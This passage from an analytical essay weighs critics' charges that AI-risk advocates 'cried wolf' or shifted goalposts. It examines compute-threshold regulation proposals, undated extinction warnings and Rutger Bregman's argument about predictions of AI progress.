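| Jimmy Wales, 2026 | Crying wolf | Mythos | Yes, by implication | No |
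| Emily Bender, May 2026 | Crying wolf, for gain | None | – | Yes |
| Marcus, June 2026 | Crying wolf, for gain | GPT-2 and Mythos | No reason given | In part |
| Goertzel, June 2026 | Crying wolf, for gain | GPT-2 and Mythos | No reason given | No |
| Ben Thompson in Stratechery, June 2026 | Crying wolf, for gain | Mythos | Yes | Hardly |
| Marcus, September 2026 | Crying wolf | None | – | Yes |
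| Ball, September 2026 | Crying wolf | None | – | Yes |
| Ball, October 2026 | Crying wolf | None | – | Yes |
| Jones, October 2026 | Crying wolf | None | – | Yes |

Part of Marcus's June post doesn't depend on the confusion. He also accused Anthropic of competing to build the kind of model it had once called dangerous, and that complaint would stand even if Anthropic had never withheld anything.

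Only two of the fourteen statements allege shifted goalposts, and neither relies on a withheld model, so removing GPT-2 and Mythos does not weaken the goalpost-shifting charge in this sample. Removing them affects only four statements, all of which make the crying-wolf charge, even though the searches favoured statements of that kind.

Wilson's argument does not depend on GPT-2, but it is still a bad one, because Wilson named nobody who had predicted extinction in 2024, and the best-known warnings of 2023 included no such date. Another reader, Arianity, had already called it "an incredible strawman" to pretend that people expected these disasters within twelve months. Weiss-Blatt's argument is better because she cited actual proposals that contained numbers.

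### Limits on computing power

Several groups have proposed regulating AI models by the amount of computing used to train them, measured in operations, or single steps of arithmetic. Developers had already passed some of the limits when the groups proposed them, and no disaster followed.

| Who proposed it | Limit in operations | What would happen above it |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | 10²³ | A ban on openly released models |
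| The Future Society | 10²³ to 10²⁶ | Outside audits, strict security, and a pause or withdrawal for models not proven trustworthy |
| Connor Leahy | 10²⁴ | No training at all |
| Future of Life Institute | 10²⁵ | Stringent regulation |
| International Center for Future Generations | 10²⁵ | A ban on openly released models |

In 2019 Leahy, then a student, decided not to publish his copy of GPT-2. By 2023 he was running Conjecture, an AI safety company, and telling the House of Lords about the risk of extinction.

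The limit of 10²³ operations looks worst in hindsight. In a 2023 report, The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, put models trained with between 10²³ and 10²⁶ operations in a class that could pose an existential risk if their aims departed badly from what people intended. But Meta had released Llama 2 for anyone to download that summer, and Epoch AI estimates that its largest version took more than 10²³ operations to train. Techdirt notes that the Center for AI Safety's proposal would have banned it.

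Weiss-Blatt concluded that all these proposals amounted to claims that passing the threshold "would bring DOOM". She quoted the investor Krishnan Rohit, who said of the threshold, "It’s always just a bit higher than where we are today". This is the goalpost-shifting charge, but it conflicts with her complaint that the groups wanted to ban models that already existed. A limit that is always above today's models wouldn't ban them. Rohit may have meant that advocates raise the limit each time developers reach it, which would be a fairer complaint if the same advocates did so.

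The usual reply is that a call for regulation is not a forecast. Americans have to register recreational drones that weigh more than 250 grams, but this is not a prediction that a drone just over the threshold will cause a crash. Regulators have to set a threshold somewhere, and they often set it low to avoid missing dangerous cases. The Future Society was similarly cautious. It wrote of models that might pose a risk *if* they were seriously misaligned, so a well-behaved model above the threshold does not refute its claim.

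This reply works better for light rules than for heavy ones. Even a tiny chance of disaster can justify asking a company to fill in a form, but banning a whole class of models makes sense only if the chance is much higher, because a ban also takes away the models' benefits. Anyone who proposes a ban at 10²³ operations therefore implies a rough estimate of the danger there, and years of harmless models above that line count against the estimate. They count most against the Center for AI Safety, which wanted a ban, and less against The Future Society, which mainly wanted audits and security. But The Future Society also set its lower bound below a model already in public use, which was a mistake whether or not it was a forecast.

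Even if a limit was mistaken, that doesn't show that anyone shifted it. The limits in the table rise a hundredfold, from 10²³ to 10²⁵, but different organisations proposed them, so it would be unfair to accuse the Future of Life Institute of abandoning a number it never proposed. There can also be good reasons to raise a limit. The institute said that its own would apply to fewer than ten existing systems, so it was trying to catch only the most powerful models, and a limit with that purpose has to rise as models grow. An advocate might also raise a limit after seeing that models above it were harmless. Critics should want advocates to do this, and an honest advocate would say that the old limit was too low.

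The closest thing to a real case of shifted goalposts is an unconfirmed claim about the protest group StopAI. Its website supposedly carried a warning of sudden extinction from models above a limit of 10²³ operations, and StopAI supposedly demanded that developers delete every such model. The group is then said to have removed the warning. If this is true, developers passed StopAI's limit without a catastrophe, and StopAI quietly removed the evidence. To show that StopAI shifted the goalposts, a critic would still need to find the new condition it put in place of the old one. StopAI is also on the fringe of the movement, so the case would be weak evidence about anyone else.

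Weiss-Blatt also argues that politicians who listen to frightened campaigners pass strict laws and then regret them. This argument doesn't depend on anyone's forecasts. Her best evidence comes from Gabriele Mazzini, who led the drafting of the European Union's AI Act. He said that the regulatory bar had perhaps been set too high and that companies might stay away for lack of legal certainty. Her other example is a Californian bill, but the governor vetoed it, so it doesn't show politicians regretting a law they passed. If strict laws do drive away useful companies, that is a reason to be wary of new ones, whatever their supporters predicted.

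### Warnings without a date

In her 2023 article, Weiss-Blatt asked whether people who predict an AI apocalypse would ever admit they were wrong if it didn't happen, and she believed they would not. One reader asked whether she would admit she was wrong if it did happen, and another answered that she wouldn't, because they would all be dead by then.

The complaint is that a warning without a date can never be proved wrong. Techdirt quotes Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute as saying that there would be no humans left "in the not-too-distant future". He said this confidently, but however long we wait, he can still say that future hasn't arrived.

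This is a reasonable criticism, but it doesn't support either of the charges in the table. Events can't refute a warning that is too vague to test, so the person who gave it hasn't yet cried wolf. That person hasn't shifted the goalposts either, because they never specified what would prove them wrong. Critics therefore can't call the same warning both untestable and refuted.

Advocates also can't take much credit for the fact that none of their predictions of catastrophe has clearly failed if most of those predictions had no date.

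One answer is that people who don't know when a disaster will come shouldn't invent a date. A seismologist can warn that a fault will produce a large earthquake without saying in which decade, and builders can act on the warning. But seismologists can use records of past earthquakes to estimate how often they will happen. There are no records of past AI takeovers, so an undated warning about AI has to rest entirely on the argument behind it.

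Another answer is that some of the warnings do have dates. Coxon spoke of the end of this decade, and Hubinger of the next ten years. In 2023 Leahy said he did not expect humanity to survive the century and wasn't even sure it would survive the decade.

A date doesn't help much, though, if the probability attached to it is low, as in Scott Alexander's example about Putin. Suppose you consider Hubinger's rough estimate of 10% and an estimate of 1% equally plausible. If everyone is still alive in 2036, the probability that his is right will have fallen only from 50% to about 48%. Leahy's two remarks are hard to test for a similar reason, since he was unsure about the decade, which will soon be over, and confident only about the century, which has more than seventy years left.

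The historian Rutger Bregman gives a more ambitious answer in *Yes, you should panic about AI* (2026). He used to side with the experts who sound reasonable, including people who called AI a con or a bubble and kept predicting that it would stop improving. He argues that this group has been wrong about AI for over a decade, while another group of experts, who sound insane, has been right repeatedly. He writes that the world is now five months ahead of the second group's scariest predictions.

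If Bregman is right about the record, it refutes the idea that these people can't make predictions that might fail, and it is evidence against Ball's view that most predictions from the industry have been wrong. But they may be counting different things. Someone can be right about how fast AI will improve and wrong about what it will do to us, just as someone in 1950 could have correctly predicted the spread of nuclear weapons and wrongly predicted a nuclear war by 1980. Bregman's two groups also leave out people who expect AI to keep improving quickly but don't expect it to kill anyone on purpose. A good record on progress is a reason to believe advocates over people who said progress would stop, but a much weaker reason to believe them over people who agree about progress and disagree about where it will lead.
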